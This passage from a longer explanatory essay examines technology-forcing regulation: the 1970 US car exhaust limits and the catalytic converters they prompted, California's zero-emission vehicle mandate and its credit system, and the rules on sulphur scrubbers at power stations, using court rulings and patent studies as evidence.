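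Suppliers were more optimistic than the carmakers. Engelhard said that it had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason why it shouldn't last 50,000. Later in 1972 it announced that a converter had lasted that long. Ford, which had developed the device with Engelhard, objected that the tests used lead-free petrol and special oil that drivers would be unable to buy, and that the longer test had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard's officials also told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public. Chrysler denied this and gave economic reasons for the switch. A supplier to regulated firms may therefore lose business if it tells the regulator what is feasible.

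### Weighing a wrongful refusal against an unnecessary delay

The carmakers took the refusal to the federal appeal court in Washington, which ruled in February 1973. General Motors had argued that "available" technology meant technology that existed when a company applied. The court rejected this because engineers could keep improving their devices until production started. It held that the EPA could predict what technology would be available, but had to show that its prediction method was reliable.

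How reliable the EPA's prediction had to be depended on how much harm a mistake would do. If the EPA refused a delay and the technology failed to arrive, the damage might be severe, since about one American job in seven depended on car production. If it granted an unnecessary delay, the air would be somewhat dirtier. The National Academy thought that one extra year would make little difference to total emissions, because the 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Refusing a delay might even make the air dirtier if the 1975 cars ran so badly that drivers kept their old ones.

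The reasoning can be written as a formula, though the court did not do so. Let p be the probability that the technology arrives in time, D the cost of a wrongful refusal and G the cost of an unnecessary delay. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)D and delaying has one of pG, so refusal is better only if

p > D / (D + G)

If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, p must be above 0.8 to justify refusing. The court could not know p, but it thought that D, the harm from a wrongful refusal, was larger than G, the harm from an unnecessary delay, and it put the burden of supporting the prediction on the EPA. This approach is workable without probabilities when one mistake is plainly worse than the other. It helps less when a hazard could be catastrophic, because G might then be enormous and just as uncertain as p.

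George Allen, an EPA official, had argued the opposite at the hearings. If the agency refused a delay and nobody could comply, it could relax the limits later, but an unnecessary delay would be hard to withdraw once companies had relied on it. The court answered that relaxing the limits late would hurt the company that was ahead. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and the cleaner systems of the time made cars drive worse. If General Motors failed to comply in 1974, the government would probably relax the limits to what General Motors could manage. Ford would then be selling cars that were cleaner but less pleasant to drive, with no reward for being cleaner. A company that foresees this has less reason to take the lead, so a regulator that plans to grant relief at the last minute if needed may discourage the research it wants.

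Leventhal also wrote that the EPA's power to enforce the limits by shutting down the industry was theoretical and "would undoubtedly never be exercised". He thought a one-year delay would strengthen the 1976 deadline, because Congress and the courts could more easily insist on a firm rule if it had a safety valve.

The court sent the case back to the EPA for a new decision within 60 days and suggested interim limits, but it did not order a suspension. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He did not think judges could assess deterioration factors, and would instead have required the EPA to let its opponents challenge its methods before it decided.

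### Converters on the 1975 models

In April 1973 the EPA granted the one-year suspension and set interim federal limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide. These were cuts of about 63% and 56% from the 1970 limits of 4.1 and 34, instead of 90%. The interim limits were close to the 1.6 and 19 that Ford had conditionally offered, and looser than the 1.1 and 8.2 that the Academy recommended for cars that kept the same catalyst throughout. According to Dexter, the interim limits, especially California's, which were stricter than the federal ones, were meant to encourage carmakers to use converters.

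Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years instead. Honda was one of two companies that made their case harder to argue. It had developed an engine that ignites a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignites a much leaner one. The EPA certified in December 1972, before the court ruled, that this engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst. The engine was a small four-cylinder, so its certification did not prove that a large American car could comply, but Ford and Chrysler had both bought licences to make the engine.

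The other was General Motors, whose officials testified that converters were ready for the 1975 models and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. A converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors badly needed better fuel economy because its 1974 cars had the worst mileage of any American carmaker's. It had also invested about $215 million in converters, by one observer's estimate, and wanted to recover the money. *Business Week* reported that the company planned to fit converters to some cars even if Congress froze the limits.

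Congress kept the interim limits. General Motors put oxidation catalysts on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% of its production, Ford on 70% and American Motors on about a third. Most new cars sold in America therefore had converters in 1975, the original deadline set by Congress, though they were meeting easier limits than Congress had first set.

### Nitrogen oxides and the three-way catalyst

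Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react at high temperatures. An engine that burns its fuel hot and completely emits less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide but more nitrogen oxides. Starting with the 1973 models, carmakers reduced nitrogen oxides by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark, both of which increased fuel use and made the car less responsive.

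An oxidation catalyst is no help, because nitrogen oxide has to lose oxygen rather than gain it. A three-way catalyst adds the metal rhodium and lets one pollutant clean up another:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

It is difficult to get both kinds of reaction at once. With too much air, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen instead of the nitrogen oxide. With too little, some of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons remain. All three pollutants fall together only in a narrow range around 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. The catalyst therefore needs an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and an electronic control that uses the sensor's signal to correct the mixture continually.

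Universal Oil Products, a catalyst maker, proposed a three-way converter in 1973. In early 1975 a vice-president of General Motors still called the system "a theoretical possibility". European firms turned it into a product, using a catalyst developed by Engelhard and a sensor developed by the German company Bosch. Two Swedish carmakers, Volvo and Saab, already used Bosch's fuel injection on some cars. High labour costs and a strong currency were hurting Swedish sales in America, and both companies were looking to new technology to defend their position.

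In June 1976 California published tests of Volvos with the new system. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, the cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides. All three figures met the original limits of the 1970 Act, which American carmakers still called impossible. The cars also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states, because they did not need recirculated exhaust or a delayed spark.

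Critics pointed out that California's test procedure was easier than the federal one, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that nobody had shown the system working on six-cylinder engines. Some also doubted that mines could supply enough rhodium. These were reasonable objections to fitting the system to every American car at once, but they did not show that the limits were impossible to meet.

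By then the original deadlines had moved several times. In July 1973 the EPA had again used its power to grant a one-year delay, this time for nitrogen oxides. In 1974 Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977, about a year after Leventhal had hoped that one delay would make the 1976 deadline firmer. In 1975 the EPA added another year because it feared that converters might emit dangerous sulphates, a problem that never materialised.

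In 1977 Congress amended the Act again. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, give the new dates, which the table sets beside the old ones, in grams per mile:

| Pollutant | Limit and date in the 1970 Act | Limit for 1975 models | Limit and date after 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 in 1980 |
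| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 in 1981 |

Dexter dates the final carbon monoxide limit a year later, to 1982. By 1978 General Motors had decided to fit three-way catalysts to all its American cars from the 1981 model year.

### Patents by carmakers and suppliers

Lee and colleagues used patents to test whether the limits led to these inventions. They searched American patent records by keyword and class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 successful applications by firms for car exhaust controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, a period when the limits were not tightened further, and rose again around the time Congress passed stricter limits in 1990.

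The statistical model relates the number of patents to the estimated cost of the control devices on a car in the previous year, which stands for how strict the rules were. In simplified form it is

expected patents = exp(a + b × cost + other factors)

with a separate b for each of seven periods. A positive b means that patents increased when compliance cost more. The estimates for three of the periods were:

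| Patents by | 1970–73 | 1978–81 | 1990–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.061 | −0.009 | 0.003 |
| Carmakers | 0.078 | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Suppliers | 0.056 | −0.006 | 0.002 |

All of these are statistically significant except the suppliers' figure for 1978–81. The other factors include the total number of car patents, so a general boom in car technology does not count as an effect of the exhaust limits. Lee and colleagues conclude that the limits induced innovation, most strongly when the limits were most ambitious, and suggest that the delays in the 1977 amendments may explain the negative figures.

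The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Every firm faces the same cost figure in a given year, so each estimate for a four-year period depends on only four cost values. Lee and colleagues also assumed that device costs did not change between 1970 and 1972, so the largest estimate in the table rests on very little variation in cost. In addition, a device's cost enters the data only when the device goes on sale, after most of the inventing is done. The rise and fall in the raw counts is better evidence than the coefficients, though it can't rule out other causes.

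Suppliers averaged about 37 patents a year and carmakers 31, so carmakers, the firms the law regulated directly, did less than half of the patenting. This fits the history, in which Engelhard, Universal Oil Products and Bosch supplied the key parts, although General Motors and Ford also did much work of their own on converters.

Lee and colleagues also looked at six firms, four of them suppliers, to test whether the American limits gave American firms a lead. Adjusting for foreign patenting lowers the estimate for the early 1970s from 0.040 to 0.025, which is only weakly significant, and removes the effect for the early 1990s. The researchers read this as partial support for the idea that strict rules make domestic firms more competitive. But patent counts don't show who had a working product first. Honda met the 1975 limits before any American carmaker, and Volvo was first to show a production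 car that met the nitrogen oxide limit. Toyota and Nissan, both among the leading patent holders, had also developed three-way catalysts, which they needed to meet tougher limits in Japan.

One clause of the Act may have weakened the incentive to be the first to develop a successful device. The government could ask a court to make the owner of an essential pollution control patent license it to competitors, if there was no reasonable alternative and competition would otherwise suffer. This would have spread the device quickly but reduced the inventor's advantage. The EPA had not applied for such an order by 1973.

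### Why carmakers took the law seriously

The investment condition suggests that firms should have waited if nobody expected the EPA to close the car industry. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how a government implements a technology-forcing rule strongly affects the resulting technology. They compare the exhaust limits with a safety rule from the same period.

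In 1970 the road safety regulator required cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. A year later it accepted a cheaper alternative, a device that stopped the car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped selling them. Airbags returned in the late 1980s, when buyers had become more willing to pay for safety.

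*Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) summarises an earlier version of Gerard and Lave's explanation, from 2002. Carmakers had more reason to believe the EPA than the safety regulator, because the safety regulator could postpone its own deadline while the EPA needed an Act of Congress. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the EPA granted three one-year delays under powers that Congress had already given it. But it could not grant a long delay, and each short one came with interim limits that still required progress, so carmakers could hope for another year but could not plan on avoiding catalytic converters altogether.

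Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the two technologies as equally ready and pay too little attention to how firms developed them. They also counted 6,357 patents on car safety, which rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose in the 1990s, much as exhaust patents did. Credibility alone does not easily explain this similarity. If carmakers and suppliers patented in a similar pattern under a rule that the regulator enforced and one that it kept changing, credibility may have mattered more for getting devices into cars than for getting them invented. The comparison with safety also complicates the results of the first patent study, because the total number of car patents strongly predicts both series. Some of the rise in exhaust patents may therefore reflect a wider upswing in car technology.

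Firms also had reasons to invest that did not depend on the EPA. General Motors wanted better mileage, the Swedish firms wanted to protect their American sales, and catalyst makers wanted a new market. The firms disagreed in public about what was possible, which made it hard for Ford and Chrysler to persuade Congress that nobody could comply. Dexter thinks that without active foreign producers, perhaps no one would have shown the three-way catalyst was practical, and Congress might have weakened the limits further.

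### Missed dates, costs and stalling engines

Opinions of the policy in the late 1970s were much less favourable than they are now. *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, a commentary from the research organisation Resources for the Future, described unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement tied up in court. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls, stresses the substantial progress and the interim limits that carmakers met by the mid-1970s. These accounts are compatible, because hydrocarbon limits arrived five years late and carbon monoxide limits at least six, but the 1975 models were far cleaner than those of 1970.

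In practice the fixed target became a series of steps. Unlike in a planned schedule, nobody knew the next step in advance, and carmakers spent part of the decade lobbying over it. There is no way to know whether Congress could have gotten the same cars for less money by announcing the steps in 1970, or whether carmakers would then have met the early steps with engine adjustments and put off the converter, as they had in California in 1964.

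Meeting the limits cost more than early estimates suggested. The National Academy expected the 1975 systems to add about $288 to the price of a 1970 car. The oxidation catalysts that met the easier interim limits added about $110. By the time cars achieved the full 90% cut in tailpipe emissions, the control devices cost about $746 a car, according to an EPA estimate cited by Lee and colleagues. Prices rose fast in the 1970s, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the extra cost fell far short of the "irreparable damage to the American economy" that Lee Iacocca of Ford had predicted in 1970.

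The Academy reported that engines stalled, stumbled and hesitated, especially after a cold start, and that recirculating the exhaust could raise fuel use considerably. These problems came largely from adjusting the engine to pollute less. The converter relieved some of them, and the three-way system relieved more. Modest limits had encouraged the adjustments, which were the cheapest way to comply, and carmakers accepted a new device only when the limits became stricter.

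Senators expected the limits to make carmakers investigate new types of engine, and many experts believed that the ordinary piston engine was too dirty to clean up. But carmakers had billions of dollars invested in that engine and mostly looked for something to attach to it. Tight nitrogen oxide limits also made some alternatives less attractive. Chrysler's lean-burn engine reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a catalyst and used less fuel, but could not meet the 1977 nitrogen oxide limit on its own. Carmakers were free to choose their method, but by the late 1970s only the three-way catalyst seemed able to meet the coming limits on both exhaust and fuel use.

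The nitrogen oxide limit was the clearest failure. Congress relaxed it from 0.4 to 1.0 a year after California published the Volvo results. The 0.4 limit began to apply with the 1994 models, eighteen years after the test cars emitted less than half that amount.

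## California's electric car mandate since 1990

In 1990 California's air pollution regulator, the Air Resources Board, ordered the largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. These had to make up 2% of the cars each company produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The board revised the rule five times before first raising a requirement in 2012. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate "a good example of overreach", because carmakers could not produce complying cars at a reasonable price.

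The rule covered the seven companies that sold more than 35,000 vehicles a year in California: Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. When the board adopted it, smog was bad enough to put the state's federal highway money at risk, and General Motors had recently presented an electric concept car and announced plans to produce it. General Motors then abandoned its original strategy and became a determined opponent of the mandate. Its experience resembles the ratchet effect, because showing the regulator what might be possible helped bring on a demanding rule.

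### A target that only batteries could meet

The mandate was formally a performance standard, but batteries were the only workable way to meet it at the time. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC 2007) therefore calls it a "de facto mandate" to develop battery cars. It probably required a bigger advance over known technology than the 1970 exhaust limits, for which chemical companies already made a rudimentary catalytic converter. According to Eisler (2021), in *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle*, no carmaker in 1990 had enough expertise to develop a zero-emission vehicle on its own. In return, the board gave carmakers eight years to meet the first step and thirteen to meet the last, compared with about four for the first limits under the 1970 Act.

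The board also had to review the state of the technology every two years. For the 1995 review, it convened a panel of battery experts. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, report that the panel expected lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries to be available but not to meet buyers' needs for range, performance and cost. The panel thought the more advanced lithium-ion and nickel-metal hydride batteries would not be ready for another 15 years.

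In 1996 the board dropped the 1998 and 2001 requirements but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In exchange, the carmakers agreed to put 3,750 demonstration electric cars on the road by 2001 and to continue battery research. This was an odd response to the panel's estimate that advanced batteries were 15 years away, which meant they would arrive around 2010, seven years too late for the 10% requirement. Carmakers might have met the smaller, earlier requirements by selling cars with mediocre batteries to enthusiasts, but the board dropped those and kept the one that its own experts' estimate implied they would miss. The estimate turned out to be about right, as carmakers began selling electric cars in large numbers around 2010.

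A second panel reported in 2000 that batteries were still far too expensive. It also found that carmakers were shifting from battery cars to hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with an electric motor and could meet similar emission goals. In 2001 the board let hybrids meet part of the requirement. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler led lawsuits against the program, and a court barred the board from enforcing the 2001 version for the 2003 models.

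| Year | Main change to the mandate |
|---|---|
| 1996 | No requirement before 2003 |
| 1998 | Very clean petrol cars can meet part of the requirement |
| 2001 | Hybrids can meet part of it too |
| 2003 | Requirements start two years later, and companies may instead build a small number of hydrogen fuel cell cars |
| 2008 | Plug-in hybrids can meet part of it, and battery cars count under the easier fuel cell option |
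| 2012 | Requirements rise for the first time, and very clean petrol cars stop counting |

### Credits for hybrids and clean petrol cars

Each carmaker complies with the mandate by collecting credits equal to a set percentage of its sales in the state. Different types of car earn different amounts, and a company with too few credits can buy them from one with a surplus. *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999) describes a November 1998 change that let some cars with measurable exhaust emissions earn partial credit towards the 10% requirement.

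Under the 2001 rules, a large manufacturer that sold 100,000 cars a year in California needed 10,000 credits, equal to 10% of its sales. According to TransportPolicy.net's guide, *California*, that 10% was made up of 2% from pure zero-emission cars, 2% from "advanced technology" partial-credit cars such as hybrids, and 6% from other partial-credit cars, which were very clean petrol models. The manufacturer had to earn only 2,000 credits from pure zero-emission cars. If a clean petrol car counted for a fifth of a credit, the manufacturer could sell 30,000 of them instead of 6,000 electric cars.

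Carmakers took up the offer. Vergis and Mehta cite a state estimate from 2010 that the mandate had brought more than a million partial-credit cars to market. In *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program*, Bedsworth and Taylor (2007) found that the program had improved air quality, though by very different means than its creators intended.

Some carmakers, however, had already chosen to work on hybrids before the credits rewarded them for it. Toyota launched its Prius hybrid in Japan in 1997, the year before the board created partial credits, and did not lobby for hybrid credits until the 2001 revision. Sam Leonard, a former head of emissions control at General Motors, thought the board should have started with hybrids, the more logical step, instead of insisting on zero emissions.

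Some credits were very easy to earn. General Motors leased out 5,000 low-speed electric vehicles, little more than golf carts, for free, and Chrysler sold thousands of similar ones. The board tried to stop this in 2003, but the same revision gave far more credit for a fuel cell car than for a battery car. General Motors later earned many credits by putting 119 fuel cell cars on the road. The company had lobbied for fuel cell credits while its researchers were working on fuel cells, and against generous credits for hybrids, a technology in which it was behind.

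Credit trading also paid newcomers. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, earned more than $500 million from selling credits after 2009, according to Capital & Main, and Fiat Chrysler bought many of them. Tesla resembled the supplier in the earlier model, but its income was less risky than the patent royalty that supplier hoped for, because regulated firms had to earn or buy credits.

### Patents, prototypes and sales

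According to PPIC's summary of Bedsworth and Taylor's study, the program had done little by 2007 to make private companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars. PPIC blames a target tied to one very advanced technology, and says the board's major changes then sent uncertain signals about demand. Bedsworth and Taylor concluded that a technology-neutral program might be more appropriate, such as one that supported significant advances in ordinary petrol cars. But the original mandate was already neutral in form, since any zero-emission car would have counted. A regulator who wants several technologies to compete has to set a target that several can meet, and in 1990 that would have meant accepting some emissions.

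Patent studies are a better guide to how much research the mandate caused. Burke, Kurani and Kenney (2000), in *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate*, adjusted for changes in overall patenting and found that American patents related to electric vehicles were falling by about one a year before 1991. From 1992 to 1998 they rose by an average of 20 a year. The study was written for the Air Resources Board, which had an interest in the answer, and the rise could have had other causes. Later research cited by Vergis and Mehta found that battery car patents began to decline in the late 1990s, after the Board first relaxed the mandate, while patents on hybrids and fuel cells kept rising.

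Comparing regulated and unregulated firms is more informative. Wesseling, Niesten and colleagues (2015) studied the world's fifteen largest carmakers, six of which fell under the full mandate. They combined each firm's electric car patents, partnerships and prototypes into a standardised score averaging zero. In the 1990s the regulated firms averaged 0.76 and the others −0.51, a statistically significant difference. But the regulated firms did not sell significantly more electric cars, and their lead in patents, partnerships and prototypes had disappeared by 2007–2011.

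The sample is small, and firms with large sales in California may have differed from the rest in other ways. But all fifteen firms had access to the same battery technology, so a worldwide improvement in batteries would not easily explain why the regulated firms were ahead in the 1990s but not later.

The low sales are harder to interpret. General Motors produced at most 842 electric cars in the 1990s and argued against the mandate on the grounds that it could not sell more. Toyota marketed 320, though demand was reportedly higher. Wesseling and colleagues suggest that carmakers may have kept sales low on purpose while they lobbied, much as Kleit's model would predict.

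Organisations other than the large carmakers did much of the inventing, holding an average of 81% of electric car patents over 1990–2010, compared with 39% for hybrids and 20% for fuel cell cars. *The electric vehicle patent data as indicators of technological development* found that, because electric cars needed such different technology, carmakers formed links with competitors and with outside firms and inventors, which was unusual in the industry.

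### Three explanations for what happened

The simplest explanation for the mandate's failure is that batteries were not ready, and both expert panels support it. Carmakers' behaviour makes it less certain, since a company that hopes to have a rule cancelled has little reason to look for buyers. Order books and internal cost records from the 1990s would help test the explanation. They could show that the panels were right, if carmakers could lease the cars only at a heavy loss, or that batteries were not the only obstacle, if carmakers turned away customers who would have paid the full cost of an electric car.

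A more favourable view is that the mandate helped bring about the electric cars that came later. In 1991 the federal government put $130 million into a battery research consortium with the three big American carmakers, and the carmakers and several utilities matched that sum. Battery developers told the 1995 panel that the mandate had been crucial in attracting outside investment. A 2007 panel judged that hybrids, which the revised mandate rewarded, were advancing the batteries and electric drive systems that future battery cars would need.

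The evidence from individual firms is mixed. Mitsubishi, Nissan and Renault were the first large carmakers to sell electric cars in quantity after 2007, and only Nissan had been under the full mandate. But Nissan already had a strong position in electric cars in the 1990s, and Renault worked with Nissan. To test whether the mandate seeded the later cars, researchers could trace engineers, suppliers and patent citations from the programs of the 1990s to the cars of 2010. If the technology in those cars came mostly from laptop and phone batteries, the mandate would deserve less credit.

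The remaining possibility is that subsidies and better batteries, rather than California's mandate, led carmakers to develop electric cars. By the late 2000s, advances in other industries had partly solved the problem of battery cost, and carmakers began to see a market. By 2009 the federal government and various states had committed $7.7 billion to manufacturing, tax credits and demonstration projects. Federal loans included $5.9 billion for Ford and $1.6 billion for Nissan. A good test would compare firms that had the same access to batteries and subsidies but different exposure to California's rule. Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, studied the 21 largest carmakers from 1991 to 2013 and found that understanding the firms' research required a global perspective.

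These explanations overlap, because the mandate may have helped bring about the subsidies. Vergis and Mehta think the mandate gave public and private funders a common focus, though they accept that its separate effect is hard to determine. In 2021 the state auditor criticised the board for doing too little to measure what each of its transport programs achieved, according to Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution* (2023).

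The comparison of regulated and unregulated firms suggests that the mandate led to extra research in the 1990s and that this effect faded after the board relaxed the rules. Better batteries and public money then probably did more than the old sales targets to create a mass market, while selling credits helped Tesla. This evidence doesn't show how much later electric cars would have arrived without the mandate.

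### How repeated revision affected credibility

The Air Resources Board could change its own deadlines, as the road safety regulator did with airbags in the 1970s. Because reviews were scheduled, carmakers also knew when they could next argue for a change. According to Vergis and Mehta, some companies invested too much because they expected the standard to last, so the firms that took the board most seriously could lose the most. Resources for the Future's *California's Evolving Zero Emission Vehicle Program* recommends more consistent requirements than in the past.

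Carmakers still did some research despite the mandate's low credibility, and Eisler argues that they did it mainly to limit their risk. A prototype costs much less than a production line, so a company that thinks a rule has an even chance of surviving may sensibly pay for the prototype and put off the factory. This would explain why the regulated firms had more patents and prototypes in the 1990s but not significantly higher sales.

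Carmakers' opposition weakened as they developed products that could earn credits. Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, classified companies' comments to regulators about the mandate. The percentages below leave out comments that sought to slow or reshape the mandate.

| Company | Opposed, 2000–06 | Opposed, 2007–13 | Supported, 2000–06 | Supported, 2007–13 |
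|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 84% | 18% | 0% | 11% |
| Chrysler | 49% | 17% | 2% | 11% |
| Toyota | 49% | 19% | 4% | 50% |
| Nissan | 17% | 0% | 17% | 97% |

Nissan made only six comments in the earlier period, so its figures for that period are weak evidence. General Motors and Chrysler also received federal rescue money during the financial crisis, which may have made it awkward for them to oppose regulation. Even so, a company with an electric car to sell had a reason to want a rule that its rivals would find harder to meet.

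The 1990 schedule already had rising steps, and the reviews gave the board regular occasions to remove or soften them. For two decades the board never used a review to demand more, so in practice the reviews worked as an escape clause and did not make the mandate a staged commitment. The mandate became more like one in 2012, when the board raised the requirements, but by then carmakers were already selling electric cars and there was less new technology left for the rule to force.

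### The federal waiver

Carmakers also had to guess whether the federal government would allow California's standards. Federal law stops every state except California from setting its own emission standards for new vehicles, and California needs a waiver from the EPA for each new standard. Waivers took a long time and were not guaranteed. Once California has a waiver, other states can copy the standard, and nine had adopted the mandate by 2012.

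By August 2025, according to UC Davis (2025), the federal government had revoked California's waiver. It had also eliminated tax credits for buying electric cars and suspended funding for a national charging network, two subsidies that supported the mandate. In its report, which responded to an executive order by the state's governor, UC Davis advised the state to bring back rules on what manufacturers supply "when politically feasible". Its other suggestions were practical, such as building larger charging sites and making remote chargers more reliable.

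Hart lists twelve conditions that make firms more likely to respond to a regulation by innovating. One is that higher authorities are unlikely to force the regulator to relax the regulation. In the investment model, if a carmaker sees a 70% chance that the board will keep a requirement and, separately, a 60% chance that the federal government will allow it, the requirement's credibility is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is just above the 0.4 at which research became worthwhile in the first example. If the federal figure falls to 30%, credibility drops to 0.21. Even complete certainty about the board would raise it only to 0.3, and the carmaker would still wait.

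## Sulphur rules for power stations and the patent evidence across industries

American power stations have released about two thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide since 1970. The gas, which forms when the sulphur in coal burns, irritates the eyes, nose and throat and contributes to acid rain. The sulphur rules required more readily available technology than California's electric car mandate, which depended on batteries that nobody could yet make cheaply. London power stations had used scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of exhaust gas, as early as 1926. Yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power stations, and power companies doubted that they worked well enough to base a law on.

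### How a scrubber works

In the most common type, the exhaust passes through a tower where it meets a mixture of water and ground limestone. Sulphur dioxide is acidic and limestone is a base, so they react:

SO₂ + CaCO₃ → CaSO₃ + CO₂

The sulphur ends up in solid calcium sulphite instead of the air. Modern scrubbers also blow air through the mixture to turn the sulphite into gypsum, and they reliably remove 95% or more of the sulphur dioxide. Dry scrubbers, which usually spray lime into the gas, cost less but remove only 80–90%.

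Early scrubbers corroded badly, and solids built up inside them. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, describe units that operators had to shut down after a few days and clear with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies preferred cheaper options. They built taller chimneys to spread the gas more widely, bought lower-sulphur coal, or cleaned coal before burning it, though commercial cleaning removes less than 30% of the sulphur.

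### Rules that made scrubbers hard to avoid

| Rule | Plants covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | New plants | At most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat |
| 1979 standard | New plants | Remove 70–90% of the sulphur dioxide, depending on the coal |
| 1990 amendments | The dirtiest plants from 1995, most others from 2000 | Hold a permit for every ton emitted |

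A plant could meet the 1971 standard without a scrubber by burning coal with very little sulphur. With the dirtiest coal, it had to remove about 85% of the sulphur. The law required the technology behind this kind of standard to be adequately demonstrated, and power companies sued on the grounds that scrubbers were not. The EPA feared that it might lose if the companies kept suing, so it set out to prove that the standard was achievable. In 1972 it paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power station run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, and public spending on sulphur research peaked in 1975. Taylor and colleagues consider the test site key to the scrubbers now used around the world. For car exhaust, by contrast, the EPA had to rely largely on test results from carmakers and their suppliers.

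Congress changed the approach in 1977 by telling the EPA to require a percentage cut in sulphur emissions. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), the aim was to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, because a plant that had to install a scrubber anyway would gain less from switching to low-sulphur coal. The resulting 1979 rule was formally a performance standard, but only a scrubber could remove so much sulphur, so in practice it was close to a technology standard.

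The 1979 standard also applied only to new plants. Power companies responded by keeping old plants running instead of building new ones, and scrubber makers sold fewer units than they had expected. A strict rule that applies only to new equipment may therefore keep old equipment in use for longer.

### Seventy-six patents a year

Taylor and colleagues found relevant patents by asking the main patent examiner in the field how he searched for earlier work. His search categories yielded 2,681 American patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1887 to 1997. The annual count never exceeded four before 1970 and never fell below 76 afterwards. Congress had funded research since 1955, so public money had not been enough to get companies patenting.

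In a narrower, keyword-based list of 1,237 patents, the highest counts were in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. Three of those years were close to new laws or standards. No law passed around 1988, but Congress had seriously considered one in 1987, and experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors were preparing for it. This suggests that an expected rule can start research even if it never becomes law.

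Taylor and colleagues then marked the years in which inventors were probably responding to an actual or expected rule. These markings accounted for 64% of the year-to-year variation in the narrower list and 39% in the broader one, where public research spending accounted for only 4%. The 64% may be too high, because somebody had to judge when each response started and stopped. The comparison also somewhat understates the contribution of public research, because the prototype scrubbers taught the whole industry how to run the equipment, and such knowledge may never appear in a patent.

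The inventors were mainly scrubber makers, many of them boiler manufacturers or engineering firms, and the power companies that used the equipment. The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one to sixteen in the 1970s. This probably weakened the ratchet effect, because suppliers gain customers when a limit gets stricter.

### Cheaper scrubbers through use

A scrubber built to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide at a standard plant cost about half as much after twenty years of development. Running costs fell as well. From the records of 88 American plants, Taylor and colleagues calculated that each doubling of the total electricity generated with scrubbers reduced running costs to 83% of their previous level. Three doublings would therefore bring costs down to

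0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.57

or 57% of where they started. Part of the gain came from staffing. In the late 1970s the people who ran the boiler usually ran the scrubber too. By the 1980s power companies were hiring chemical engineers or training specialists in scrubber chemistry.

The EPA helped this knowledge spread by funding a regular conference on sulphur control from 1973. Before the 1977 amendments, only 20% of the co-author links in the conference papers joined people from different types of organisation, such as a power company and a supplier. That share rose substantially after the 1979 standard. Taylor and colleagues suggest that strict rules encouraged collaboration, though people may also have become readier to work together once the argument over whether scrubbers worked had died down.

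Companies gained this experience only because the rules had made them buy scrubbers while the equipment was still poor. Taylor and colleagues therefore argue against funding research until a technology matures and only then requiring it. Their argument is strongest when a crude version already works and its failures cause financial losses rather than deaths, as with scrubbers.

### Tradable permits

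The 1990 amendments repealed the requirement to remove 90% and capped the industry's total emissions at about half their 1980 level once the programme was fully in force. The government gave each plant permits, each allowing it to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell its spare permits to one that emitted more. If cutting a ton costs one plant $100 and another $400, both gain when the first makes the cut and sells its permit to the second for $250.

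Permits also make a better scrubber worth more to a plant. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Under the old rule, removing 98% instead of 90% would keep another 8,000 tons out of the air but earn the plant nothing. With permits at $300 a ton, those 8,000 tons would be worth $2.4 million a year.

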